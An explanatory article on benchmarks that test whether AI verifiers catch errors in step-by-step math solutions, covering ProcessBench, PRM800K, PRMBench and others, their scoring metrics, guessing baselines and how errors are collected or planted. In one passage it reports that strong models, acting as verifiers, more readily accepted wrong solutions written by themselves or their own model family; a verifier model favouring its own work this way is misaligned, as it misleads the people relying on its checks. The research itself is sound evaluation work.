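# Benchmarks that test whether AI verifiers catch errors in step-by-step reasoning

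## What does a benchmark of flawed solutions measure, and how is it scored?

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it usually writes out a series of steps leading to an answer, and any step can be wrong. Developers therefore often use a model to check the finished solution for mistakes. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator, and the model that checks it is called the verifier. The same model can do both jobs.

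A benchmark for verifiers is a collection of correct and flawed solutions, with labels marking the first error in each flawed one. The verifier receives each problem and solution without the labels, and its score reflects how often its verdicts match them. Most of these benchmarks use mathematics, because people can determine whether a step is right with more certainty there than in most fields.

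### A flawed solution and two ways to check it

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error, print a short example. The problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model wrote the solution, which runs like this, with the steps numbered from zero:

- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
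- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The first error is in step 2. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the wrong sign leads to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

Here the wrong answer reveals the error, but flawed solutions often reach the correct answer, for example because two errors cancel out or an unproved claim happens to be true. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, experts found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. A program that only compares final answers with an answer key would accept all of these flawed solutions. Problems that ask for a proof have no short answer to compare.

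One kind of verifier is a critic model, a general language model prompted to go through the solution and explain its verdict in words. Zheng and colleagues show how QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, critiqued the cosine solution. It tested the identity in step 2 with an angle of 30°, found that cos 150° and cos 30° have opposite signs, and identified step 2 as the error.

The other kind is a process reward model, or PRM, which developers train to give each step a correctness label or a score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, makes the same distinction between numerical scores and written critiques. Scores are turned into a verdict with a threshold, so the same PRM can reach different verdicts at different thresholds. Suppose a PRM gave the four cosine steps 0.97, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the first step to fall short is step 2, and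 the PRM has found the error. With a threshold of 0.3, every step passes and the solution counts as sound. With a threshold of 0.95, the PRM wrongly rejects step 1.

The meaning of a PRM's score depends on how its developers labelled the training data. Some had people judge each step. Others had a model continue the solution many times from a given step and counted how often it reached the right answer, which is much cheaper. Zheng and colleagues object that a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step, so a PRM trained this way learns partly to predict whether the model will succeed, not just whether the step is correct.

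The most direct use of a verifier is to choose the best of several solutions that a generator has written to the same problem. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) list 42 approaches to building verifiers for this purpose in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. Verifiers also supply rewards in training, which shift the generator towards whatever the verifier approves. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the generator is trained to produce more like it. Zheng and colleagues also have a longer-term aim, scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that is too hard for most people to check unaided.

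### The three tasks

Researchers can ask a verifier to judge every step, to judge the solution as a whole, or to locate the first error or report that there is none. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of leading models' solutions to olympiad problems, uses all three tasks. ProcessBench uses only the last. Each of its solutions has n steps, s₀ to sₙ₋₁, and the verifier returns the index of the first step it judges wrong, or −1 if it finds no error.

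A verifier's verdicts on every step also determine its answers to the other two tasks. The solution counts as flawed if the verifier rejects any step, and the first error is the first step it rejects. But the position of the first error doesn't show whether the later steps are correct.

Steps after the first error are hard to grade. Step 3 of the cosine solution applies a true statement about cosine to an angle that should not be there. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of such steps as debatable, so they stop at the first error. Pandit and colleagues count any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, even if its own calculation is right. A verifier that judged each step by itself would therefore lose marks on their step-by-step task for accepting step 3. How later steps are labelled makes no difference on the first-error task.

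Researchers often pool the steps of all solutions before calculating a step-by-step score, so longer solutions count for more. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that carry out tasks with software tools, reports a pooled score in which one run of 30 steps counts as much as ten runs of three steps.

### From verdicts to scores

A hypothetical verifier checks 200 solutions, 100 flawed and 100 sound. It correctly identifies the first error in 60 of the flawed solutions, flags the wrong step in 15 and accepts the other 25. It accepts 90 of the sound solutions and wrongly flags the other 10. Three rates describe its behaviour.

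| Rate | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (C) | Flawed solutions that the verifier flags, at whatever step | 75% |
| Localisation rate (L) | Flawed solutions in which it names the correct first error | 60% |
| Acceptance rate (A) | Sound solutions that it passes | 90% |

Two summary scores combine them:

Balanced accuracy = (A + C) / 2

Balanced F1 = 2AC / (A + C)

The first is the ordinary mean and the second is the harmonic mean. When the verifier has to name the step, L replaces C. The invented verifier's balanced F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / 1.50, or 72%. If a flag at any step is enough, it is 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / 1.65, or about 82%. The same verifier behavior gives scores ten points apart, so a balanced F1 means little unless the reader knows which task it scores. Real gaps can be wider. Pandit and colleagues report that GPT-5 flagged 93.67% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify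 when it judged every step, but named the correct first error in 62.66% when the prompt asked for that step directly.

Part of that gap comes from the prompt. When Pandit and colleagues instead had GPT-5 judge each step and took the first step it marked wrong as its answer, its balanced F1 for identifying the first error rose from 69.72% to 75.66%. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points but lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker open model, by nearly twelve.

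The 15 solutions flagged at the wrong step add nothing to the localisation rate, whether the verifier was off by one step or seven. Some benchmarks report more detail about such mistakes. *OpenClawBench* (2026), which covers faults in the runs of software agents, also reports the distance between the named step and the true one. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logical and scientific reasoning, separates flagging a step before the first error from missing that error. It finds that prompted language models lean towards flagging too early and PRMs towards missing the error.

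Balanced F1 uses the harmonic mean to penalize verifiers that hardly discriminate between sound and flawed solutions. A verifier that accepts everything has A = 100% and C = 0, so its balanced F1 is zero. One that rejects everything has A = 0 and also scores zero, even if it sometimes names the right step by luck. More generally, balanced F1 can never exceed twice the smaller of the two rates. On the whole-solution task, either constant policy gets a balanced accuracy of 50%. Llama-3.3-70B comes close to accepting everything on Hard2Verify. It passed 97.62% of the sound solutions and found the first error in 1.27% of the flawed ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 49.44% but a balanced F1 of only 2.50%.

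Ordinary F1 can give a high score to a program that flags everything. It is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of bad items that get flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are right). If a share π of the items is bad, flagging everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of π and an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, calculates this for R-Judge, a set of 571 records of AI agents' behaviour, 52.7% of which are labelled "unsafe". A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five real models that could distinguish unsafe records from the rest to some degree.

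Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness when most solutions are sound. AgentProcessBench measures the share of all runs in which the first error the verifier reports, or its report of none, matches the label. If 10% of solutions were flawed, the invented verifier would score 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87% on this measure, while a verifier that accepted every solution would score 90%.

Balanced F1 doesn't show whether a low-scoring verifier rejects sound solutions or misses errors, so readers also need the two rates it combines. On the MATH subset of ProcessBench, which is drawn from competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.1% and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 6.5%. Llama accepted only 2.7% of the sound solutions, while Qwen accepted 98.3% of them but located only 3.4% of the errors.

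The score also depends on settings that have little to do with the ability to find errors. For PRMs with numerical scores, Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that did best on grade-school problems and kept it for the harder ones. Choosing a separate threshold for each subset raises Skywork-PRM-7B's result on the OlympiadBench subset from 22.9% to 27.1%. For open critic models, they took a majority vote over eight attempts. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 57.8% on OlympiadBench with the vote, but 34.6% with a single attempt in which it always chose the most likely next word.

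### Names that change their meaning

Papers disagree on whether a "positive" is a correct solution or a flawed one, and every related term flips with the choice.

| What happens | If "positive" means correct | If "positive" means flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts a sound solution | True positive | True negative |
| Verifier flags a flawed solution | True negative | True positive |
| Verifier accepts a flawed solution | False positive | False negative |
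| Verifier flags a sound solution | False negative | False positive |

Pandit and colleagues use the middle column, as does *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which compares 37 models as solvers and checkers. So when *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifiers as sources of training rewards, reports 33.6% false positives for one model, those are wrong answers that the verifier accepted. OpenClawBench uses the right column, so its false positives are needless alarms. LSR-Ben uses neither definition and counts false positives only within flawed solutions, as alarms raised too early.

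The term "F1" is also ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues use it for the score that Pandit and colleagues later renamed balanced F1, and papers as recent as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still call that score F1. *PRMBench* (2025), which grades every step, reports a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for flawed ones, so its scores are not comparable with ProcessBench scores.

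### What guessing earns

A random guess about whether a whole solution is correct will be right half the time. If the verifier must instead name the first error, a nine-step solution allows ten answers (the nine steps and "none"). A random guess is then right about 10% of the time on both flawed and sound solutions, which gives a balanced F1 of 10%.

A guesser that says "none" with probability p and otherwise picks one of n steps at random does little better. Its acceptance rate is p and its localisation rate is (1 − p)/n, so its highest possible balanced F1 is 2/(1 + √n)². For nine steps, that maximum is 12.5%, reached when it says "none" a quarter of the time.

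On Hard2Verify, whose solutions average just over nine steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B gets a balanced F1 of 37.28% for naming the first error, which is weak but about three times what blind guessing could earn. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model performs well below chance because they define random guessing as 50% on both rates and apply that baseline to naming the first error too.

Random guessing is also less accurate on longer solutions. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculated how often a guesser who knows that a ProcessBench solution contains an error would find the first error by picking a step at random. The rate is 20.8% for the grade-school problems and 13.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, which has longer solutions. Accuracy would therefore drop by seven points between these subsets even for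 a guesser that didn't read the solutions.

Errors are not spread evenly over a solution, so a fixed rule might locate them better than a random pick. Naagarajan and Streif tried always naming the first, the middle or the last step. The best of these rules scored between 15.7% and 22.7% on the four subsets, close to the random pick. This is a strength of ProcessBench, because it means a step's position alone reveals little about where the error is. The fixed rules are still a useful baseline. On OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B located 17.9% of the errors and the best fixed rule located 17.0%, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the PRM because it also had to decide whether there was an error at all.

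### When most solutions are sound

Balanced scores give flawed and sound solutions equal weight, however many there are of each. This makes verifiers easier to compare, but it doesn't measure how many of the solutions a verifier flags in use will actually be flawed.

Give the invented verifier 1,000 solutions of which 10% are flawed. It catches 75 of the 100 flawed ones. It also rejects 10% of the 900 sound ones, which makes 90 false alarms. More than half of its 165 alarms are mistaken, and only 60 of them point to the right step. The general rule, with π for the share of flawed solutions, is

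Share of alarms that are true = πC / (πC + (1 − π)(1 − A))

The share of flagged solutions that are actually flawed is 88% when half of all solutions are flawed, 45% when one in ten is, and 7% when one in a hundred is. Balanced F1 is 82% in all three cases, or 72% if the verifier must name the flawed step.

Working systems also raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector for failed runs of software agents and set it to flag 10% of the good runs. A quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that look for made-up references in papers, and assumes that about 2% of references are made up. At that rate, one in every six to ten flags from the best checkers is correct. The checkers that flag most readily detect at least 87% of the fabrications, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags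 is correct. Varying the assumed share between 1% and 5% hardly changes the ranking of the checkers, but it does change how much of a human reviewer's time they waste.

Someone who uses the verifier to select solutions cares about the ones it accepts. Of the 1,000 solutions above, it accepts 810 sound and 25 flawed ones, so 97% of the accepted solutions are sound, compared with 90% of all 1,000. Lu and colleagues define the verifier gain as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. Here the gain is 7 percentage points. The same verifier would raise the share of correct solutions from 50% to 78% for a generator that is right half the time, a gain of 28 points, and from 10% to 29% for one that is right a tenth of the time.

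Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 generator-verifier pairs, letting each generator try up to ten times until the verifier accepted a solution. The predicted gains tracked the actual gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three. But the calculations above treat the verifier's two rates as fixed when the generator changes, and in these experiments the rates changed. Models that were good at solving problems were more likely, as verifiers, to accept a wrong solution if they or a model from their own family had written it.

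## How are models' own mistakes collected at several levels of difficulty?

A verifier's catch rate depends partly on whose mistakes it has to catch. The most direct way to get realistic mistakes is to collect natural errors, which a model makes on its own while solving a problem. Researchers give problems to a generator, keep its solutions and have people mark the first wrong step in each. The scores also depend on which problems and generators they choose, where they divide the steps, and how many error-free solutions they include.

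### PRM800K

The first large collection was training data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a reward model learns more from labels on every step than from labels on final answers alone. They used problems from MATH, a public set of 12,500 competition problems, and generated solutions with a single model, a version of GPT-4 trained to put each step on its own line. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

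A reward model learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake, so Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best process reward model (PRM) so far. They retrained the PRM between rounds of labelling. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because a flawed solution often starts with correct steps.

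The finished PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, picking from many solutions to each. It beat both a majority vote and a reward model trained only on final answers. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, which the large PRM labelled in place of humans. The model trained on step labels again did better.

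PRM800K works less well as a test. In the phase that produced most of the data, labellers stopped at the first error, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the flawed test solutions from this phase also end there. A program could therefore locate the error in each of these solutions by always picking the last step. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions that could serve as test cases. The errors also come from one generator, and most were collected because one particular PRM missed them. For a verifier with different weaknesses, they might be easier or harder to catch than a random sample of the same generator's mistakes.

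### BIG-Bench Mistake

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIG-Bench Mistake, a test made up of 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn. The solutions cover five tasks that lie mostly outside mathematics and need no expertise to check: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic and closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. The model wrote each solution one step at a time, and each step ended at a line break.

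In one example, the model sorts four words alphabetically. Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", which reappears in its proper place in the final answer. The answer is right, but the fourth step is still the first error.

For each of the four tasks that people labelled, Tyen and colleagues picked 255 solutions with wrong answers and 45 with right ones, because labelling was expensive and they wanted it to yield as many errors as possible. This left very few solutions without mistakes in some tasks. In logical deduction, the labellers found mistakes in 294 of the 300 solutions, so any estimate of how often a verifier accepts sound solutions to that task would be based on only six solutions.

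None of the five models was good at finding the errors. GPT-4 did best, naming the right step (or correctly reporting no error) in 52.87% of cases when it judged each step separately. Correcting errors was easier. Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and let it redo the solution from there. On the object-tracking task, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% when it restarted from a random step. They concluded that finding the error was the main obstacle to self-correction.

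Newer models have made the first half of that result outdated. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the same test on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored between 64.3% on word sorting and 92.0% on object tracking, compared with 35.0% and 62.3% for GPT-4 in their table. But GPT-4 got those scores when it had to name the step straight away. Tyen and colleagues had already raised its object-tracking score to 90.67% by making it reason about every step first. The same prompt lowered its logical deduction score to 10.33%, far below o3's 82.7%.

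### ProcessBench's problems and generators

PRM800K draws on a single set of problems, and the tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake are all simple, so neither can show how a verifier performs as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, designed ProcessBench to cover several levels of difficulty. They took problems from the test sets of four public collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

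Twelve open models wrote the solutions, eight from the Qwen family and four from Meta's Llama family, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Different models phrase their steps differently and make different mistakes, so learning one generator's patterns helps a verifier less than it would on PRM800K. But the mix of generators varies by tier. Zheng and colleagues left four of the less accurate models out of both olympiad tiers, and they lost the MATH solutions of two others because of a bug in their code.

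| Tier | Generators | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | Flawed, but with the right final answer | Share of flawed solutions written by models of 70B parameters or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12 | 207 | 193 | 7 | 18% |
| MATH | 10 | 594 | 406 | 94 | 31% |
| OlympiadBench | 8 | 661 | 339 | 161 | 45% |
| Omni-MATH | 8 | 759 | 241 | 259 | 47% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows that a third of the flawed grade-school solutions come from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Neither model wrote any of the olympiad solutions. If a verifier does worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, the cause could be the harder problems, the mistakes themselves, which come from larger models and may be subtler, or both. Comparing only solutions from the six generators that appear in all four tiers would be fairer, but it would leave just 102 flawed solutions in the grade-school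 tier.

Which model wrote a solution can also indicate whether it is sound. In the GSM8K tier, Qwen2-1.5B has 37 flawed solutions and 4 sound ones, while Qwen2.5-72B has 2 flawed and 21 sound. A program given only the name of the model behind each solution could correctly classify 274 of the tier's 400 solutions as flawed or sound. Verifiers don't see the name, so they would have to recognise the model's style, and they would still have to identify the erroneous step. On the olympiad tiers, knowing the model doesn't help separate flawed solutions from sound ones, because every model there has more flawed solutions than sound ones.

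### Where one step ends

The simplest way to divide a solution is to cut it at the blank lines, which models tend to put between paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues found this too inconsistent, because some solutions had so many blank lines that the pieces were not complete thoughts, while others packed several parts of the argument into one long paragraph.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a replication study, had the same problem. It needed at least two steps per solution, and splitting at blank lines excluded between 0% and 14% of each model's solutions across the four models tested. The prompt asked for each step on its own line, but if a model did this without adding blank lines, its whole solution was counted as one step.

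Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones without changing the text. In one solution about the foci of an ellipse, the original put the general equation on a separate line in the middle of a sentence, and the new version keeps the sentence together. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they dropped those whose final answer had changed. This makes the steps more uniform, but one model determines where every step begins. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is also one of the twelve generators and one of the verifiers they tested.

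How a solution is divided into steps can decide whether a verifier gets credit. In the cosine solution from ProcessBench, step 2 contains the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and also uses it to get from 208° to −28°. A verifier that objects only to the use still names step 2 and gets full credit. If the identity and its use were separate steps, that verifier would name the step after the error and get no credit. Finer steps also leave more wrong answers to choose from.

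Longer solutions make near misses rarer too. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), when models named the wrong step in PRM800K solutions, with a median of 12 steps, they were within one step of the true error about 25% of the time. On another dataset, with a median of five steps, they were that close 45% to 60% of the time. Much of this gap comes from length alone, because a randomly placed error and wrong guess would be adjacent 17% of the time in a 12-step solution and 40% of the time in a five-step one. The models' wrong predictions were somewhat closer to the error than chance on both datasets.

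Researchers have not agreed on the right step size. *StepMathAgent* (2025) had GPT-4o divide solutions into roughly 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 steps. As the number of steps rose, the scores that models gave first moved closer to human scores and then further away. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that PRMs can reject valid work just because a solution is split at an awkward point, particularly in program code, where the parts depend on one another more than successive lines of algebra do.

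### Balancing right and wrong answers

A random sample of solutions would be mostly sound for easy problems and mostly flawed for hard ones, leaving too few of one kind to measure how a verifier handles it. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each final answer with the reference, then sampling equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. They also tried not to take too many from the weakest or strongest generators. The finished benchmark has 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for each of the other tiers.

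Flawed solutions outnumber sound ones even though right and wrong final answers are balanced, because some right answers rest on flawed reasoning. Of the 3,400 cases, 2,221 are flawed and 1,179 are sound. The flawed share rises from 52% in GSM8K to 76% in Omni-MATH, the hardest tier, where a third of the flawed solutions reach the right answer.

The drift does no direct harm to balanced F1, but it would distort plain accuracy. A program that rejected every solution would judge 52% of the grade-school cases correctly and 76% of the Omni-MATH cases. Tyen and colleagues saw this effect in their data, where 85% of the answers were wrong. Making models reason about every step led them to flag more mistakes. They did considerably worse on solutions without mistakes, but this had little effect on overall accuracy because there were so few such solutions. The opposite imbalance also occurs. Only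 11.2% of the 1,152 PRM800K steps used in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) were wrong, which favours a verifier that accepts everything.

Balancing also affects which models' mistakes end up in the benchmark. Strong models rarely fail grade-school problems, so most of the wrong answers to those problems have to come from weaker models. Some groups are still small, such as the 241 sound solutions in the Omni-MATH tier. An acceptance rate of 80% on that group has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so small differences between verifiers may be due to chance.

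### Where the errors fall

Zheng and colleagues report that a large proportion of first errors in ProcessBench fall in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and in steps 1 to 5 for the two olympiad tiers. A large proportion would be expected in these ranges because the solutions are short. Flawed GSM8K solutions average 5.3 steps, so steps 0 to 3 make up about three quarters of a typical one.

Labelling only the first error also pushes the labels forward. Suppose every step had the same chance h of being wrong. The first error would then fall on step k with probability

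P(first error at step k) = h(1 − h)ᵏ

which shrinks with every step, since a later step can only hold the first error if all the earlier ones are sound. With h = 20%, the first three values are 20%, 16% and 12.8%. Early labels therefore don't prove that models are more careless at the start. In the olympiad tiers the errors actually begin to cluster at step 1, perhaps because opening steps often just restate the problem or recall a known fact.

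Other collections of natural errors have a similar pattern. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers six models' reasoning about sound recordings, first errors are most common around steps 2 and 3 and much rarer after step 4. Pandit and colleagues found that frontier models usually start their olympiad proofs well and go wrong after a few steps.

A verifier could gain a little from this regularity. If a fixed rule, such as always naming the first step, locates a share q of the errors, a program that uses it and otherwise answers "none" at the best possible rate gets a balanced F1 of

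2q / (1 + √q)²

which comes to between 16% and 21%, depending on the tier, for the best of the simple rules that Naagarajan and Streif tried. A rule tuned to the peak of the distribution might do slightly better.

A solution's length also partly indicates whether it is flawed. About 18% of the flawed MATH solutions have ten or more steps, compared with 9% of the sound ones. Three quarters of these long solutions are flawed, compared with 59% of all solutions in the MATH tier.

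Errors can be far easier to locate from position alone in other datasets. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of AI systems doing scientific tasks, 68.1% of first errors are at step 0, so always naming step 0 would be right that often, against about 7% for a random pick. The researchers attribute this partly to their set-up, in which the first real action is usually a call to a software tool. In the software-agent datasets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, largely because of how people had written the labels. They recommend reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best fixed rule. To keep the comparison fair, they choose the rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half.

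Some evidence suggests that verifiers do no better when errors come early, and may even do worse. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and o3-mini tended to place errors later than they really were. On *PRMBench*, which uses planted errors, several PRMs did better the later the wrong step came, while proprietary language models performed steadily regardless of its position. Results for prompted models are mixed, since *LSR-Ben* found them more inclined to flag errors too early.

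### Older generators and short answers

Researchers still compare new verifiers on ProcessBench, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does, but its twelve generators all date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model. Pandit and colleagues rated them "weak" to "medium" in 2025, when they built Hard2Verify from solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. By 2026 standards the twelve are weak, and a verifier that catches a false cosine identity from a small Qwen model may still miss a much stronger model's mistakes.

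ProcessBench also has few open-ended problems, which ask for a proof or an argument instead of a short answer. Pandit and colleagues put the share at 10.3%, compared with 78.5% in Hard2Verify. They counted Omni-MATH problems as open-ended if they were missing from a subset whose answers a rule-based program can check, and treated the other three tiers as having none. This gives about 350 cases, roughly a third of the Omni-MATH tier. For most of the other problems in ProcessBench, a verifier can work out the final answer or recall it from training, and use it as a clue to whether the solution went wrong.

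## What changes when errors are planted on purpose?

Researchers can take a correct solution, alter one step and record which one, instead of waiting for a model to make a mistake. Some apply a fixed rule, such as swapping two steps, and others ask a language model to write the mistake. They know where each error is and what kind it is, and they can choose how subtle it is and how often each kind occurs. But the alteration can leave traces in the text that let a verifier find the error without checking the reasoning.

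### One error, planted in two ways

A shop buys 6 boxes of 24 cups for £150 in total. Nine cups break, and the shop sells the rest for £2 each. The table shows a correct calculation of the profit and two altered copies in which step 2 adds the broken cups instead of subtracting them.

| Step | Correct solution | Later steps unchanged | Later steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 24 = 144 | 6 × 24 = 144 | 6 × 24 = 144 |
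| 2 | 144 − 9 = 135 | 144 + 9 = 153 | 144 + 9 = 153 |
| 3 | 135 × 2 = 270 | 135 × 2 = 270 | 153 × 2 = 306 |
| 4 | 270 − 150 = 120 | 270 − 150 = 120 | 306 − 150 = 156 |

In the unchanged copy, step 2 ends with 153 but step 3 starts with 135. A short program could find this mismatch without reading the problem, by comparing each step's result with the number that opens the next step. If every flawed solution in a benchmark looked like this, the program would get a balanced F1 of 100% by reporting the step before the mismatch.

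In the recomputed copy, all four sums are right and every number carries over. To find the error, the verifier has to check the steps against the problem and recognize that broken cups can't be sold. But the final answer is now wrong, so a verifier that solves the problem itself and gets £120 can detect that there is an error somewhere. Comparing answers wouldn't reveal the error in the unchanged copy, which still ends with the right answer.

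Natural errors tend to resemble the recomputed copy, because a model usually continues from the number it has just written. But recomputing doesn't make an error subtle. If step 2 had been 144 − 9 = 125, checking it with a calculator would have revealed the mistake.

### MathCheck-GSM

*Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple form of this method. Its test set, MathCheck-GSM, has four versions of each of 129 grade-school problems from GSM8K: the original, a reworded one, one with an irrelevant detail and one that asks for a different quantity. With one flawed solution per version, there are 516 to check.

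GPT-4-Turbo received each problem with a correct solution and was told to make the solution go wrong from a given step and reach a wrong answer. Human checkers accepted 81.4% of the altered solutions, so the model failed to plant a suitable error in almost a fifth of cases.

The prompt for some of the tested models includes two worked examples, which show both ways of planting an error. In one, the incorrect sum 32 + 42 = 84 carries into the next step, 84 − 35 = 49. In the other, the last step is 20 + 12 = 8, but the solution still gives the correct sum, 32, as its answer. Both are arithmetic errors that a calculator could find.

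Every solution in this part of the test contains an error, and the verifier's prompt states this. The score therefore measures only how often the verifier locates the error, and a verifier that rejects every sound solution could still do well. OpenAI's o1-preview found 94.1% of the errors, GPT-4o 87.8% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 59.5%, so the best score was already close to the maximum in 2024.

A model can get better at solving problems without getting better at checking solutions. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base solved 49.8% of the problems and located 30.8% of the errors. The version trained further with reinforcement learning solved 79.5% of the problems but located only 28.1% of the errors.

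GPT-4-Turbo might spot the errors it planted more easily than other models do. Zhou and colleagues argue that any such advantage is small, because models rank similarly on questions that GPT-4-Turbo didn't rewrite. But those questions test whether a model can judge a final answer, not whether it can locate an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo at judging final answers but 6 points lower at locating planted errors. An advantage for GPT-4-Turbo on its own errors could explain this reversal, although Claude may simply be worse at locating errors.

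### PRMBench

*PRMBench* is much larger and sorts its errors by kind. GPT-4o created the errors by rewriting fully correct solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of step-by-step labels, with a different prompt for each kind. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps. A typical solution has 13 steps, two of them flawed.

After a program removed badly formatted output, five volunteers checked 10% of the solutions. They judged whether each altered solution was plausible, whether it was wrong and whether the error was the intended kind. More than 92% passed. If the unchecked solutions are similar, up to about 450 of them would fail these checks.

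The categories fall into three groups. Simplicity covers needless steps, soundness covers false ones, and sensitivity covers missing conditions and traps. The last category contains no errors. Its 165 alternative correct solutions, written by the reasoning model QwQ, test whether a verifier accepts an unfamiliar method.

| Group | Category | What is wrong with the solution | Average of 14 PRMs | Average of 4 proprietary models | People |
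|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Some steps add nothing | 50.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | The reasoning loops back to an earlier step | 52.9 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A step contradicts an established fact | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Soundness | Step consistency | A step contradicts another step | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A step uses a rule that doesn't apply here | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
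| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A step makes a false claim very confidently | 64.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A necessary condition is missing | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A step looks right but has a subtle change | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Nothing | 95.3 | 99.3 | 96.2 |

The scores are PRMScores, and the published results match equal weights for the F1 scores on correct and flawed steps. Suppose a share π of the steps is flawed and a guesser flags a share q of all steps at random. Its score is

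PRMScore = πq / (π + q) + (1 − π)(1 − q) / (2 − π − q)

This is highest when q = π, where it equals 50% no matter how common errors are. So blind guessing can score at most 50 in the categories with errors. Tossing a coin for each step scores about 43, because only 16% of the steps are flawed.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest overall score of any model on the full benchmark, 68.8. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2, and people scored 83.8. The human scores are rough, because each one in the table comes from one volunteer checking 50 solutions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current verifiers can do.

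Many PRMs scored badly because they accepted almost every step. ReasonEval-7B passed 95.5% of the correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of the flawed ones. GPT-4o flagged 58.2% of the flawed steps, but it also rejected about one correct step in six.

A redundant step may be true, so a PRM trained to judge correctness can reasonably accept it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged just 5.4% of the redundant steps, which reflects its training more than its ability to find mistakes. The error-free category also inflates PRMs' average sensitivity score from 57.0 to 69.7, which moves it from below their soundness average of 60.0 to well above it.

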